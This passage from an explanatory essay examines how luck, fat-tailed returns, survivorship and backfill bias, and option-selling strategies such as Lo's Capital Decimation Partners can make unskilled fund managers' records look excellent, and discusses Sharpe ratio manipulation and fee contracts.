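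A power law has the same effect without a fixed bad year. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* uses the term "hidden tail" for the part of a distribution beyond the largest observed value. After 120 months, the chance that next month's loss will be the worst yet is about one in 120, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the shape determines how much such losses add to the average. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, those beyond the one-in-120 level make up 4% of the true average loss at an α of 3, 20% at 1.5 and 38% at 1.25, and a typical ten-year record leaves out most of that contribution.

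Taleb estimates α from the losses that did occur and calculates the mean from the formula, instead of averaging the data. He calls the result the shadow mean. It is only as accurate as the estimate of α, and the method doesn't work for a clean record from the nineteen-in-twenty strategy, because such a record has no losses from which to estimate α.

### Does it help to use monthly returns?

Most of this evidence concerns daily returns, but investors usually judge funds by monthly returns. A month's return is roughly the sum of its 21 or so daily returns, and by the central limit theorem, sums of many independent draws with a finite variance approach a bell curve.

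Returns approach the bell curve slowly as they are measured over longer periods. Gopikrishnan and colleagues found that returns on the S&P 500 kept their power-law shape for periods of up to four days and began to move towards the bell curve over longer ones. *Are the contemporary financial fluctuations sooner converging to normal?* puts the visible change at about 16 days, and *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) puts it at several weeks to a few months.

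The fatness of tails also differs between markets. Boor, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?*, found that American shares still resembled a Student t with an α of about 4 over periods of around five days, while Brazilian shares had reached about 10. They also warn against fitting power laws to returns over long periods. The usual method selects the part of the tail that looks most like a power law, so it gives a finite exponent even when the distribution is turning into a bell curve.

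Taleb wrote in 2008 that he saw no evidence of such convergence, but his own table suggests otherwise. Between one-day and 66-day returns, kurtosis fell for 37 of the 43 variables, and the median fell from 7.8 to 4.4. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. He replies that kurtosis tends to fall in small samples and then jump when a large move arrives. That is a fair point, since even 56 years contain only about 210 periods of 66 days. Caution is also warranted because the centre of the distribution becomes bell-shaped long before the tails do. *Fitting Accumulated Stock Returns with Tempered Skew t-Distribution* (2026) still fits S&P 500 returns over 20 to 120 days with lopsided power-law tails, which it cuts off only far from the centre.

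The objection is mostly right for a fund that holds a broad mix of shares, because the average of its monthly returns behaves much as textbooks assume. It doesn't hold for a fund whose result depends on an event that has not happened yet, such as a crash, because adding up 21 daily returns from a period without a crash gives a monthly return that doesn't reflect one either.

### Returns that are not independent

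The κ calculation assumes independent draws, which market returns are not. Moves in the S&P 500 more than about 20 minutes apart are almost unrelated in direction, but their sizes stay related for months, so turbulent days come in clusters. To test how much this matters, Gopikrishnan and colleagues shuffled their one-minute returns into random order. The sums of the shuffled returns quickly approached a bell curve, so the clustering had kept the tails fat.

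Because of clustering, an average therefore needs more data than κ implies. But the amount needed has a ceiling if returns are uncorrelated and have a finite variance, because the variance of their sum then grows in proportion to n, and a mean absolute deviation can never exceed the standard deviation. So 75 observations from a Student t with α = 3, or 114 from the Pareto, are always enough to match 30 from a bell curve. Taleb's figures of 120 and 543 are above this ceiling, which doesn't require returns to be independent.

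Calm markets can last for years, which is the more serious consequence for investors. A fund's record from such a period may cover a hundred months, but it is evidence only about calm markets, and its standard deviation understates how much the fund's returns would vary in turbulent ones.

### Estimating the tail itself

Statisticians have a branch of their subject for rare events, extreme value theory, and its existence is an obvious objection to Taleb's pessimism. Instead of fitting one curve to all the data, it uses only the largest observations and extrapolates from them. The best-known method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest losses and a threshold u just below them:

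1/α = average of ln(loss / u) over the k losses

If the losses are independent, the typical error in α is about α divided by the square root of k.

Li and Peng tested how well such extrapolation works. Starting with data from the 1990s, they estimated the daily loss that the S&P 500 should exceed on 1% of days, and compared that estimate with the index's actual returns on 6,656 days from 2000 to June 2026.

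| | Expected | Estimated once, in 1999 | Updated every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which the loss exceeded the limit | 67 | 123 | 87 |
| Share of days in the 2008–09 crisis | 1% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Share of days in the 2020 crash | 1% | 50% | 37.5% |

The updated limit was fairly accurate over the whole period, and on the days when losses exceeded it, they averaged 96% of the size the method predicted. This partly answers Taleb's complaint that risk limits leave out how large the losses will be on bad days. But during the crises, when an investor would have needed the limit most, losses exceeded it far too often.

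Li and Peng also found that the general scale of price moves changed in crises, but α was no lower than in calm periods. When they divided each day's move by the volatility a standard model had predicted for it, α rose to about 4.7, high enough for a finite kurtosis. Part of the fat tail therefore comes from switching between calm and turbulent periods. A manager can respond by taking smaller positions once markets become turbulent, though this doesn't help on the first day of a crash.

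Taleb's main objection to extreme value theory is that nobody knows the tail exponent α well enough. Across some 40,000 estimates from economic data, he found a typical error of more than 1, which is the difference between an α of 2 and an α of 3. Even a smaller change in α can make the expected loss beyond a high threshold more than ten times larger.

How far he is right depends on the amount of data. Li and Peng had 9,179 days of data and used about 200 extreme losses. A fund with ten years of monthly returns has 120 observations, and the worst 5% are six months. With six observations, the typical error is 41% of α. If the estimate is 3, the true α could easily be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.2, so the variance may or may not exist.

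More data doesn't settle the shape of the far tail either. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* compares power laws with stretched exponentials, which eventually fall off faster and have only finite moments. It finds that a stretched exponential can come as close to a power law as one likes over any limited range. If the two differ only for once-in-a-century events, the choice between them matters little in practice to most investors, but it does matter to someone who has borrowed so much that one such event would ruin them.

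Extreme value theory is therefore more useful for the markets a fund invests in than for the fund's own record. An investor who knows what the fund owns can take a fall from the long history of those markets, such as the 12% day in 2020, and work out what the fund would lose. The invented fund with a beta of 1.5 would lose about 18%, whether or not its five-year record contains such a day.

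## How a crowd of investors yields lucky winners and hides its losers

Selection errors arise when many people invest and the audience hears only about the winners, whether or not returns have fat tails.

### Ten thousand managers

In *Fooled by Randomness*, Taleb imagines 10,000 fund managers who have no skill. Each has an even chance of making or losing $10,000 each year, and anyone who loses money leaves the business. The number of managers halves every year, leaving about 313 after five years (Bankers Anonymous, *Book Review*, 2013).

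In general, if N managers start and each has a probability p of a good year, whatever happened in earlier years, then

expected number with T good years in a row = N × p^T

For records that state returns instead of wins, a similar formula gives the highest Sharpe ratio to expect from N unskilled managers.

Taleb then lowers each manager's chance of a good year to 45%, so that the average manager loses $1,000 a year. He still counts 184 managers with five good years in a row. A population made up entirely of bad managers therefore produces a few excellent records.

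He concludes that the number of excellent records depends far more on how many people started than on how skilled they are. The formula supports this only in part. Doubling the number of starters, N, doubles the number of winners, but the chance of a winning year, p, is multiplied in once for each year, so lowering it from 50% to 45% removes 41% of the five-year winners and 65% of the ten-year ones. The number of starters matters more in practice because it can vary a thousandfold, while few managers have odds far from 50%.

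Real funds win less often than Taleb's 45%. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, regularly compares funds with its indices. Its *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio, 2025) reports that from 2001 to 2024, an average of about 36% of American funds that invest in large companies beat the S&P 500 each year. At that rate, four or five funds out of 800 would beat it five years running by luck alone.

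Funds with similar holdings win and lose together, so the number of repeat winners varies much more than it would if each fund were an independent coin toss. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed the 334 large-company funds that were in the top half of their group in 2021. By chance, 21 of them should have stayed there in each of the next four years, and 15 did. The scorecard treats this as evidence that success is mostly luck. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Because the funds' results are linked, neither finding is strong evidence of luck or skill.

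### How much a streak should change an investor's mind

Suppose that 1% of managers are skilled and beat their benchmark in 60% of years, while the other 99% beat it in 50%. Out of 10,000 managers, about eight of the 100 skilled ones and 309 of the rest would beat it five years in a row, so about 2.5% of these winners would be skilled.

Under Bayes' rule, each good year multiplies the odds of skill by 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2, whatever the starting odds. Five good years therefore multiply them by 2.5, and ten by 6.2. The table shows how much the result depends on the prior, the share of managers the investor believed to be skilled before seeing the record.

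| Share of managers who are skilled | Chance of skill after 5 straight wins | After 10 straight wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 22% | 41% |
| 50% | 71% | 86% |

Two investors can look at the same record of ten wins in ten years and reasonably put the chance of skill at 6% and 86%. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how common skill is, and counting winners is a poor way to find out. If none of the 10,000 managers had skill, about 313 would win five years in a row, give or take 17. If 1% had skill, the expected number would be 317, which is too close to 313 to distinguish from no skill. If 10% had skill, there would be about 359 winners, enough for a complete list of winners and losers to reveal it. Bootstrap tests, which compare the alphas of a whole population of funds with what luck would produce, use more of the information in each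 record.

The number of managers who started can also affect an investor's estimate of how common skill is. In *Skill vs. Luck*, uni412, a reader of the book, was puzzled that Taleb would trust a five-year winner from a group of ten much more readily than one from a group of 10,000. If the investor already knows that 1% of managers are skilled, the chance that the winner is skilled is 2.5% whatever the size of the group. But if the investor doesn't know how common skill is, a winner from the small group is some evidence that it is common, because ten unskilled managers have only a 27% chance of producing one. A group of 10,000 will produce winners whether or not anyone has skill.

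Taleb says that without more information he prefers to reserve judgment. Alex Kozinski, who reviewed the book for *The Wilson Quarterly*, replied that this is not safe either, because better information takes time and money, and ignoring the obvious inference can be a mistake. That is true, but the inference can change the odds very little. If the prior probability that an investor is skilled is 1%, five straight wins raise the chance of winning in the sixth year from 50.1% to 50.2%, which would not justify much of a fee.

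The nineteen-in-twenty strategy has no alpha, but it has a 77% chance of producing five good years in a row. If 100 of the 10,000 managers used it, they would add about 77 perfect records, ten times as many as 100 skilled managers would.

### Buffett and the orangutans

Warren Buffett, the American investor who built up Berkshire Hathaway, used the coin-tossing argument long before Taleb. In a 1975 memo about the Washington Post's pension fund, quoted in Fortune's *The 1975 Buffett memo that saved WaPo's pension* (2013), he imagined 1,000 "coin managers", of whom 31 would have perfect records after five tosses. In 1984, he argued that some successful investors did not owe their success to luck.

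In *The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville*, Buffett (1984) describes a contest in which 225 million Americans call a coin toss every morning and drop out when they are wrong. After 20 days, about 215 people have called every toss correctly and start writing books about their methods. The same contest among 225 million orangutans would produce about as many winners. But if 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, people would look for a cause there, such as what the zookeeper fed them. Buffett then presents nine records, seven from investment firms and two from pension funds, that he traces to one teacher, Benjamin Graham, who taught at Columbia University and advised investors to buy shares only when they cost much less than the underlying business was worth.

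The argument depends on how Buffett chose the group. He accepts this, and says that if he had just searched thousands of records for these names, readers should stop reading. He says he had identified all of them as superior investors more than 15 years earlier, before 1970. We can check how they did afterwards by ignoring his published figures for earlier years. The table shows how far each fund's investors were ahead of an index after paying the manager. It leaves out Buffett's own partnership, which ended in 1969.

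| Manager or fund | Lead over the index in the full record, points a year | Lead from 1970 on |
|---|---|---|
| Walter Schloss (1956–84) | +8 | +11 |
| Tweedy, Browne (1968–83) | +9 | +7 |
| Sequoia Fund, run by Bill Ruane (1970–84) | +7 | +7 |
| Stan Perlmeter (1965–83) | +12 | +8 |
| Rick Guerin (1965–83) | +16 | +3 |
| Charles Munger (1962–75) | +9 | −5 |

Five of the six were still ahead, four of them by a wide margin. Sequoia is the best evidence because Buffett recommended its manager, Ruane, before the fund had a record, so hindsight cannot have played a part. Ruane was the only manager Buffett recommended to his own investors when he closed his partnership, and Buffett said at the time that a lead of four percentage points a year would be solid. Guerin and Munger did much worse after 1969. Munger's investors gained 4% in total from 1970 to 1975, while the Dow Jones index returned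 36%.

Buffett also says that the group took far less risk than average, which is not true of Guerin and Munger. Over 1973 and 1974, Guerin's investors lost 62% and Munger's lost 53%, while the S&P 500 lost 37%.

In the article, Buffett doesn't report how many of Graham's many students became investors, or how many of those did badly. If the Omaha zoo had housed 19% of all orangutans, it would be no surprise that 40 of the 215 winners came from there. Buffett comes closest to a full count with Graham's own firm, where he was one of four junior employees in the mid-1950s. He could trace three of the four, and all three had excellent records.

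Buffett also recognises that the winners count as separate successes only if they made their calls independently. If 100 people copy one man's winning calls, that is one success. Buffett answers that the portfolios hardly overlapped: Schloss held over 100 obscure companies and Ruane bought large ones. But different shares can do well for the same reason. Buffett's figures for 1971 to 1983 give a correlation of about 0.55 between Schloss's yearly lead over the S&P 500 and Ruane's, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. Both trailed the index in 1972 and 1980, and beat it by more than 17 points in 1977, 1978 and 1981.

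Thirteen years give only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the records partly reflect one shared bet on cheap shares. Cochrane and Moskowitz would not count the return on such a bet as alpha once a low-cost fund can follow the same rule, though hardly anyone could have bought such a fund in 1970. Buffett's argument makes pure luck an unlikely explanation for the group as a whole, but it is better evidence for Graham's method than for each manager's separate skill. Berkshire's much longer record allows a stronger test of Buffett's own skill.

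### When the runner-up is the better bet

So far, every unskilled manager has taken the same risk. If some take more than others, the very best results come mostly from the risk-takers. Suppose half of all managers are skilled and careful, with a true alpha of two points a year and a standard deviation of four. The other half are unskilled gamblers, with a true alpha of minus two and a standard deviation of 12. If luck follows a bell curve, an investor who sees one year's result can draw these conclusions:

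| Result compared with the benchmark, points | Chance that the manager is skilled |
|---|---|
| −10 | 4% |
| −5 | 40% |
| 0 | 73% |
| +5 | 73% |
| +10 | 40% |
| +15 | 4% |

A manager who is five points ahead is a good bet, while one who is 15 points ahead is almost certainly a gambler.

A larger crowd makes it more likely that a gambler finishes first. With one manager of each kind, the careful one does better 62% of the time. With 500 of each, the best gambler will typically be about 34 points ahead of the benchmark and the best careful manager only about 14. *A normative theory of luck* describes a general version of this result from a 1991 model: as the number of competitors grows, the top performer is likely to be the one whose results vary most, regardless of their average. The paper adds that this encourages weak competitors to take excessive risks, because they have no other way to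 finish first.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) found a similar pattern in a simulated game with many rounds. According to SBYNews' *We Should Follow Those Who Finish* (2012), the most skilled players ended up in the second tier, whose members were reliably competent. Players in the top tier had often been lucky early on or taken big risks that happened to pay off. Denrell and Liu therefore advise people to learn from those whose performance is high but not exceptional.

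Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of those who survive repeated selection can first rise and then fall, even if skill has nothing to do with risk-taking. Fat-tailed luck can also make the highest results less informative, even when everyone takes the same risk. Suppose half of all managers have a true alpha of two points and the other half have minus two, and everyone's luck follows a Student t distribution with a tail exponent of 3 and a standard deviation of about seven points. Of those who beat the benchmark by ten points, 75% are skilled. At a lead of 20 points the share falls to 67%, and at 40 points to 60%. The share falls because a very large lead takes a very large stroke of luck, and a small difference in alpha hardly changes the chance of getting enough.

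If all managers take the same risk and luck follows a bell curve, a better result always means a higher chance of skill, so an investor shouldn't always choose second place. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* summarises a study of academics by Liu and Tsay, in which the gap between citations and merit was widest for work with moderately high success, because the most successful work needed both quality and early recognition. When a fund has outstanding results, it makes sense to find out how much risk it took.

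### How losing funds leave the data

The losers in Taleb's simulation quit. Mutual funds disappear when their owners close them or merge them into other funds, and after a merger the company usually advertises the record of the surviving fund. Survivorship bias is the error of judging the whole group by the funds that are left. The 2025 scorecard by Ganti and colleagues shows how many American funds investing in domestic shares survived to June 2025:

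| Length of period | Funds at the start | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,177 | 97% |
| 5 years | 2,106 | 85% |
| 10 years | 2,498 | 64% |
| 15 years | 2,833 | 51% |
| 20 years | 2,373 | 37% |

Only 6% of the funds that existed 20 years earlier beat the S&P Composite 1500, a broad index of American shares. If all the successful funds survived, they make up 17% of the survivors. Someone who looks only at the survivors would then see a success rate almost three times the true one.

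Poor performers disappear more often. Ganti and colleagues found that 23% of funds in the bottom quarter for the five years to December 2020 had merged or closed by December 2025, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. According to Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026), 66% of the active funds that invested in large, fast-growing companies in June 2006 had closed by June 2026. Fewer than 1% of the original group had beaten the average index fund in the same category.

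Funds often close in other countries too. By the end of 2025, 52% of Australian funds had merged or closed within 15 years, according to Financial Newswire's *Three-quarters of active managers underperformed*. In New Zealand, the figure was 47% over 15 years but only 16% over ten, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA New Zealand Year-End 2025*. In Canada, Wealth Professional's *Active managers struggle again as SPIVA Canada data shows benchmarks still winning* reports that 47% of funds holding Canadian shares disappeared in a decade.

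Counting only surviving funds raises average returns more in longer samples, because more of the losers have disappeared. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, estimated that it adds 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and one point a year in samples longer than 15 years. Jensen found an average shortfall of 1.1 points a year, so a long sample of survivors could make the typical mutual fund appear to match its benchmark.

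An investor can't correct a surviving fund's record by subtracting that one point. That would work only if all funds, open or closed, had the same true alpha, and then there would be no reason to study individual records.

### When survival makes luck look lasting

Survivorship can also make it seem that winners keep winning. Suppose 1,000 funds have no skill, and each has even odds of beating or trailing its benchmark every year. The margin is always ten points for 400 volatile funds and two points for 600 calm ones. Any fund that trails by ten points closes. After two years, 100 volatile funds remain, all of which were ten points ahead in both years, while the calm funds matched their benchmark on average. A researcher who had only the survivors would conclude that last year's winners are a good buy.

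Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, analysed this link between volatility and survival. Their numerical examples showed that the link could be strong enough to explain the then-recent evidence that a mutual fund's past returns predict its future ones. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser, in *J-Shape of Performance Persistence*, objected that Brown and colleagues had sorted funds into only two groups. With more groups, survivorship produces a J-shaped pattern in which the worst earlier performers later do better than those in the middle, whereas lasting differences in skill would make later performance rise steadily with earlier performance.

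The direction of the bias also depends on what makes funds close. If volatile funds close only after two bad years in a row, every survivor that lost in the first year won in the second, while half of the first-year winners then lost, so performance appears to reverse. Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship bias and attrition effects in measures of performance persistence*, found such false reversals in simulations where survival depended on several years of returns. Carhart and colleagues found evidence that the survival of American mutual funds also depends on several years of returns, and that restricting a sample to survivors weakens the evidence that performance lasts. For these funds, survivorship bias seems more likely to hide some persistence than to create it.

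### Hedge funds choose what to report

Hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy people, give investors less information. Liang notes in *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead* that they report to commercial databases voluntarily, and that researchers using different databases have found different amounts of survivorship bias. Early estimates of this bias were mostly two to three percentage points a year, well above those for mutual funds.

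Backfill bias arises because a fund that joins a database can usually add its earlier returns, and managers are more likely to apply after a good start. Suppose a firm starts four small funds with no skill, whose yearly results vary around the benchmark with a standard deviation of eight points. After three years it closes three of them and reports the best. On average, that fund will have beaten the benchmark by nearly five points a year. Its returns are real, but the database omits the other three funds.

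Malkiel and Saha (2005) measured backfill bias and survivorship bias in TASS, a large hedge fund database. Returns that funds added retroactively averaged more than five percentage points a year higher than returns reported as they happened. Between 1996 and 2003, the average return of surviving funds was 4.4 percentage points a year higher than that of all funds. An investor can avoid much of the backfill bias by ignoring returns from before a fund joined the database.

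Funds can also stop reporting, and the missing final months often matter most. If a fund gains 1% a month for two years, then loses half its value and never reports the last month, the database shows a 27% gain even though investors lost 37%. Some successful funds also stop reporting, because they have all the money they want and no longer need to advertise. Their absence makes returns in the database look worse than they should.

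### Able managers who lose their funds

Closures also remove managers who were only unlucky, as Taleb points out. In a passage quoted in The 7 Circles' *Fooled By Randomness 5*, he writes that two bad years are enough to end a risk-taker's career. A skilled manager with a true alpha of two points a year and a standard deviation of eight has a 16% chance of trailing the benchmark in both of the first two years.

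Closing funds after poor returns can make managers as a group look less skilled than they are, even in a database that includes every closed fund. Suppose each of 100 managers has an even chance every year of beating the benchmark by nine percentage points or trailing it by seven, which gives each a true alpha of one point. Their employer closes any fund that trails in its first year.

| Outcome | Number of funds | Estimated alpha, points a year |
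|---|---|---|
| Trails in year 1 and closes | 50 | −7 |
| Leads in both years | 25 | +9 |
| Leads, then trails | 25 | +1 |

The 50 survivors have an average estimated alpha of five points, which is four points above the truth. This is ordinary survivorship bias. But the average over all 100 funds is minus one point, two points below the truth. It is too low because the closed funds never had a second year in which their luck could even out, and each of their short records counts as much as a longer one. Economists call this downward error reverse survivorship bias.

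Giving every year equal weight, instead of every fund, solves the problem in this example. The 150 yearly results average exactly one point, which is enough to measure the group's average skill. But the closed funds' records are too short to show which of them had skilled managers. Researchers who estimate an alpha for each fund and then count the positive ones can therefore understate how common skill is.

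### Is the US stock market itself a survivor?

The same question arises for whole markets. The equity premium is the average return on shares above that on safe government bills, and economists have mostly estimated it from American data. Taleb points out that an investor in 1900 could just as well have chosen Russia or Argentina, where shares did far worse. Jorion agrees, and cites a study he wrote with William Goetzmann (1999) that compared 39 stock markets between 1921 and 1996. After inflation, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%.

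Luck could produce a gap of that size. If all 39 markets had the same expected return, and each varied independently with a standard deviation of 20 points a year, the best would average nearly five points a year above the rest over 76 years. Real markets move together and many have shorter histories, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, the high American return doesn't prove that American shares had better prospects in 1921.

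The whole equity premium is much harder to explain this way. Suppose a market has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. The records of surviving markets then overstate the expected return by about one point a year, and 37% of markets survive for a century. An overstatement of four points would require a yearly chance of ruin of about 4%, and fewer than 2% of markets would last that long. Russian shares became worthless after the revolution of 1917, but most of the major stock markets of 1900 still exist. Survival may well explain a point or so of the American premium, but probably not most of it.

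The dispute matters for deciding how much to hold in shares, but less for judging a manager of American shares, because the manager's benchmark earned the same lucky return.

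## Strategies with steady gains and rare large losses

The nineteen-in-twenty strategy is hypothetical, but selling insurance against rare events produces a similar pattern of returns. The seller earns a small premium most of the time and occasionally pays out many times as much. In financial markets, the most direct way to sell such insurance is to sell put options.

### Selling insurance against a crash

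A put is an option to sell at an agreed price, called the strike. Shareholders buy puts as protection. If the strike is well below the current price, the put is "out of the money" and pays only after a large fall. The seller collects a premium at the start and owes the difference if the price ends up below the strike.

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, gives an example with real prices. On 20 December 1991, the S&P 500 stood at 387. A put expiring in March 1992 with a strike of 360, about 7% below the index, cost $4.625 per unit of the index. Selling 2,300 contracts, each covering 100 units, brought in $1.06 million. The table shows how the trade could end for a seller with $10 million of capital.

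| Change in the index by March | Seller's profit or loss | As a share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise, or a fall of less than 7% | +$1.1 million | +11% |
| 10% fall | −$1.6 million | −16% |
| 20% fall | −$10.5 million | −105% |
| 30% fall | −$19.4 million | −194% |

If the index doesn't fall much, the put loses value as its expiry date approaches, and the seller reports the decline as profit. By 17 January 1992 the index had risen to 419 and the put's price had dropped to $1.125, so the seller could report a gain of $805,000, or 8.1%, after four weeks. Someone who sells new puts every month can keep reporting such gains for years. The record looks smooth because the market's ordinary ups and downs have little effect on what the seller finally earns.

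A simpler invented fund earns 1% more than cash each month, except that it has a 1-in-100 chance each month of losing 99% instead. Its expected excess return is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99%, which is zero. The chance of getting through n months without a loss is 0.99^n, so about 55% of such funds reach five years without a losing month and 30% reach ten. After ten years without a loss, a fund has more than tripled its investors' money relative to cash. But the 99% loss applies to accumulated gains too, so if it comes in the last month of the ten years, investors have about $3 left of every $100 they put in.

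In *Fooled by Randomness*, Taleb tells a story about two neighbours who treat such risks differently. Nero Tulip is a cautious trader who accepts smaller profits to avoid any chance of ruin. John trades high-yield bonds, the debt of companies that are fairly likely to default. These bonds pay extra interest in normal times but can fall sharply in a crisis, so John's returns resemble a put seller's. He becomes much richer than Nero, then loses his job and most of his fortune in the crisis of 1998. Before that summer, anyone comparing their records would have hired John. The story isn't evidence of how often this happens, because Taleb chose the ending. At the invented fund's odds, more than half of traders like John would still be ahead of traders like Nero after five years.

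### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo used market prices to construct the record of an imaginary hedge fund, which he named Capital Decimation Partners. The fund started with $10 million in January 1992 and, through December 1999, sold S&P 500 puts on each monthly expiry date, with strikes about 7% below the index and no more than three months to run. It sized its position so that the margin, the deposit the exchange requires from a seller, stayed at about 60% of its capital.

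| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Value of $100 after eight years | $2,721 | $367 |

The record begins four years after the crash of October 1987, when the index fell by 20.5% on the worst day. If it had fallen that much just after the fund's first trade, the fund would have lost about $11 million, which is more than its capital.

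The one warning in the record came in August and September 1998, when the index lost 14% and the fund lost 32%. But the market then recovered, October and November were the fund's two best months, and the fund finished the year up 87%. Because of those two months, the skewness of its 96 monthly returns is slightly positive, at about +0.25, so the usual measure of lopsidedness does not show the risk of large losses even after eight years.

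Lo's figures slightly overstate the fund's returns. His accounts for 1992 show the first batch of puts earning $1.87 million, although the fund received only $1.06 million for it. Correcting this lowers the first year's return from 47% to roughly 39%, still far above the index's 14%.

An investor who saw the fund's trades would recognise the strategy, so Lo also describes a second fund that never sells an option. It buys more of a share when the price falls and sells when the price rises, in amounts calculated to reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put. In one week of his example, a share drops from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund raises its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013, mostly with borrowed money. To an outsider this looks like bargain hunting, especially if the fund does it with 500 shares. Investors therefore sometimes need to know what a manager will do when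 prices fall, as well as what the manager owns.

### How to raise a Sharpe ratio without skill

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows that a manager with no skill could get the highest possible Sharpe ratio by selling out-of-the-money puts and some out-of-the-money calls (options to buy). Selling puts brings in regular income in exchange for a large loss in a crash. Selling calls gives away the best returns, which raise the standard deviation more than they help the average.

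A manager can also improve the Sharpe ratio by borrowing more after a poor start. Suppose a strategy has an expected return of five percentage points a year above cash and an annual standard deviation of 15 points, but has only matched cash over its first five years. If it performs as expected for the next five, its ten-year Sharpe ratio will be about 0.16. Doubling the position for those five years would raise the ratio to about 0.21, because the better half of the record would then count for more.

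In 1998 a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, boasted of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". Goetzmann and colleagues, relying on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, write that this ratio appears to have come partly from selling puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. The fund's manager and museum officials recalled that he had told the museum the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if the shares behind the options fell by more than 30%.

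### The manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch later looked for a measure that managers could not improve by such tricks. They present it in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007):

Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln(average of [(1 + r) / (1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ))

Here r is the fund's return in each period, r_f is the risk-free return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Θ is the steady yearly return above cash that this investor would value as highly as the fund's actual returns. If ρ is 3, the formula raises each period's result to the power −2. A month when the money halves relative to cash adds 4 to the sum being averaged, a month that matches cash adds 1, and a month when the money doubles relative to cash adds only 0.25. A higher average gives a lower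 Θ, so large losses lower the score much more than large gains raise it.

Borrowing more after a poor start doesn't help, because each period adds its own term to the sum regardless of what came before. The four economists deal with option selling by choosing ρ so that the benchmark has the highest expected score for anyone without special information. Selling options at prices consistent with that ρ then lowers the expected score.

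The next table compares two invented funds with the same average return and Sharpe ratio. Returns are relative to cash, and ρ is 3.

| | Fund with rare losses | Fund with rare gains |
|---|---|---|
| Return in 19 months out of 20 | +2% | 0% |
| Return in the other month | −18% | +20% |
| Average monthly return | 1% | 1% |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Θ, if rare months occur as often as expected | 7.6% a year | 9.2% a year |
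| Θ, if the record contains no rare month | 23.8% a year | 0% |

With the rare months included, Θ ranks the fund with rare gains higher, while the two funds have the same Sharpe ratio. Without those months, Θ wrongly ranks the other fund far ahead. Θ changes the weight of each return in the record, but it cannot account for a loss that has not happened. For example, with Lo's monthly figures and a ρ of 3, Θ is more than 20 points a year higher for his imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, than for the S&P 500.

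### Why fee contracts do not keep out imitators

Many hedge funds charge "two and twenty", which means 2% of the money they manage each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. If performance measures can't detect hidden risk, investors might want a contract that only a skilled manager would sign. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) use an invented manager called Oz to show why such a contract is so difficult to write.

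Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat government bills by 10 points a year. He sells 111 bets that each pay the buyer $1 million if a particular event with a 10% chance happens that year, such as a very large rise in the S&P 500. The fair price is $100,000 a bet, so he now has $111 million, which he puts into government bills yielding 4%. He has a 90% chance of owing nothing, in which case the fund grows to $115.5 million. Otherwise he pays out $111 million and his investors are left with $4.5 million. He has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time exceed $19 million.

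The same method can copy any series of returns above a benchmark. Suppose the manager has w dollars and wants to multiply them by x relative to the benchmark. The manager sells c bets that each pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/x, at their fair price of 1 − 1/x dollars. To cover them all, the manager needs

w + c × (1 − 1/x) = c, which gives c = x × w

With probability 1/x, the bets don't pay out and the manager keeps x × w dollars. A manager can therefore copy a lead of α a year for T years with probability (1 + α)^(−T).

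| Yearly lead to be copied | Chance of lasting 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Modest success is the easiest to fake. Spectacular records are harder to copy for long.

An imitator who copies a skilled manager's lead of 3% a year for ten years can expect at least 74% of the fees that the manager would earn with the same initial fund. Delaying the fees makes little difference. Suppose a $100 million fund pays a single fee after ten years, equal to 20% of its final lead over the benchmark. If the benchmark has doubled, the imitator has a 74% chance of receiving $13.8 million.

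Another remedy is to make managers invest their own money in the fund, but they can still expect to profit from the strategy. The bets are fair, so they don't change the expected value of the manager's stake, and the manager still collects fees. The manager may also be able to cancel out the stake's risk with private trades.

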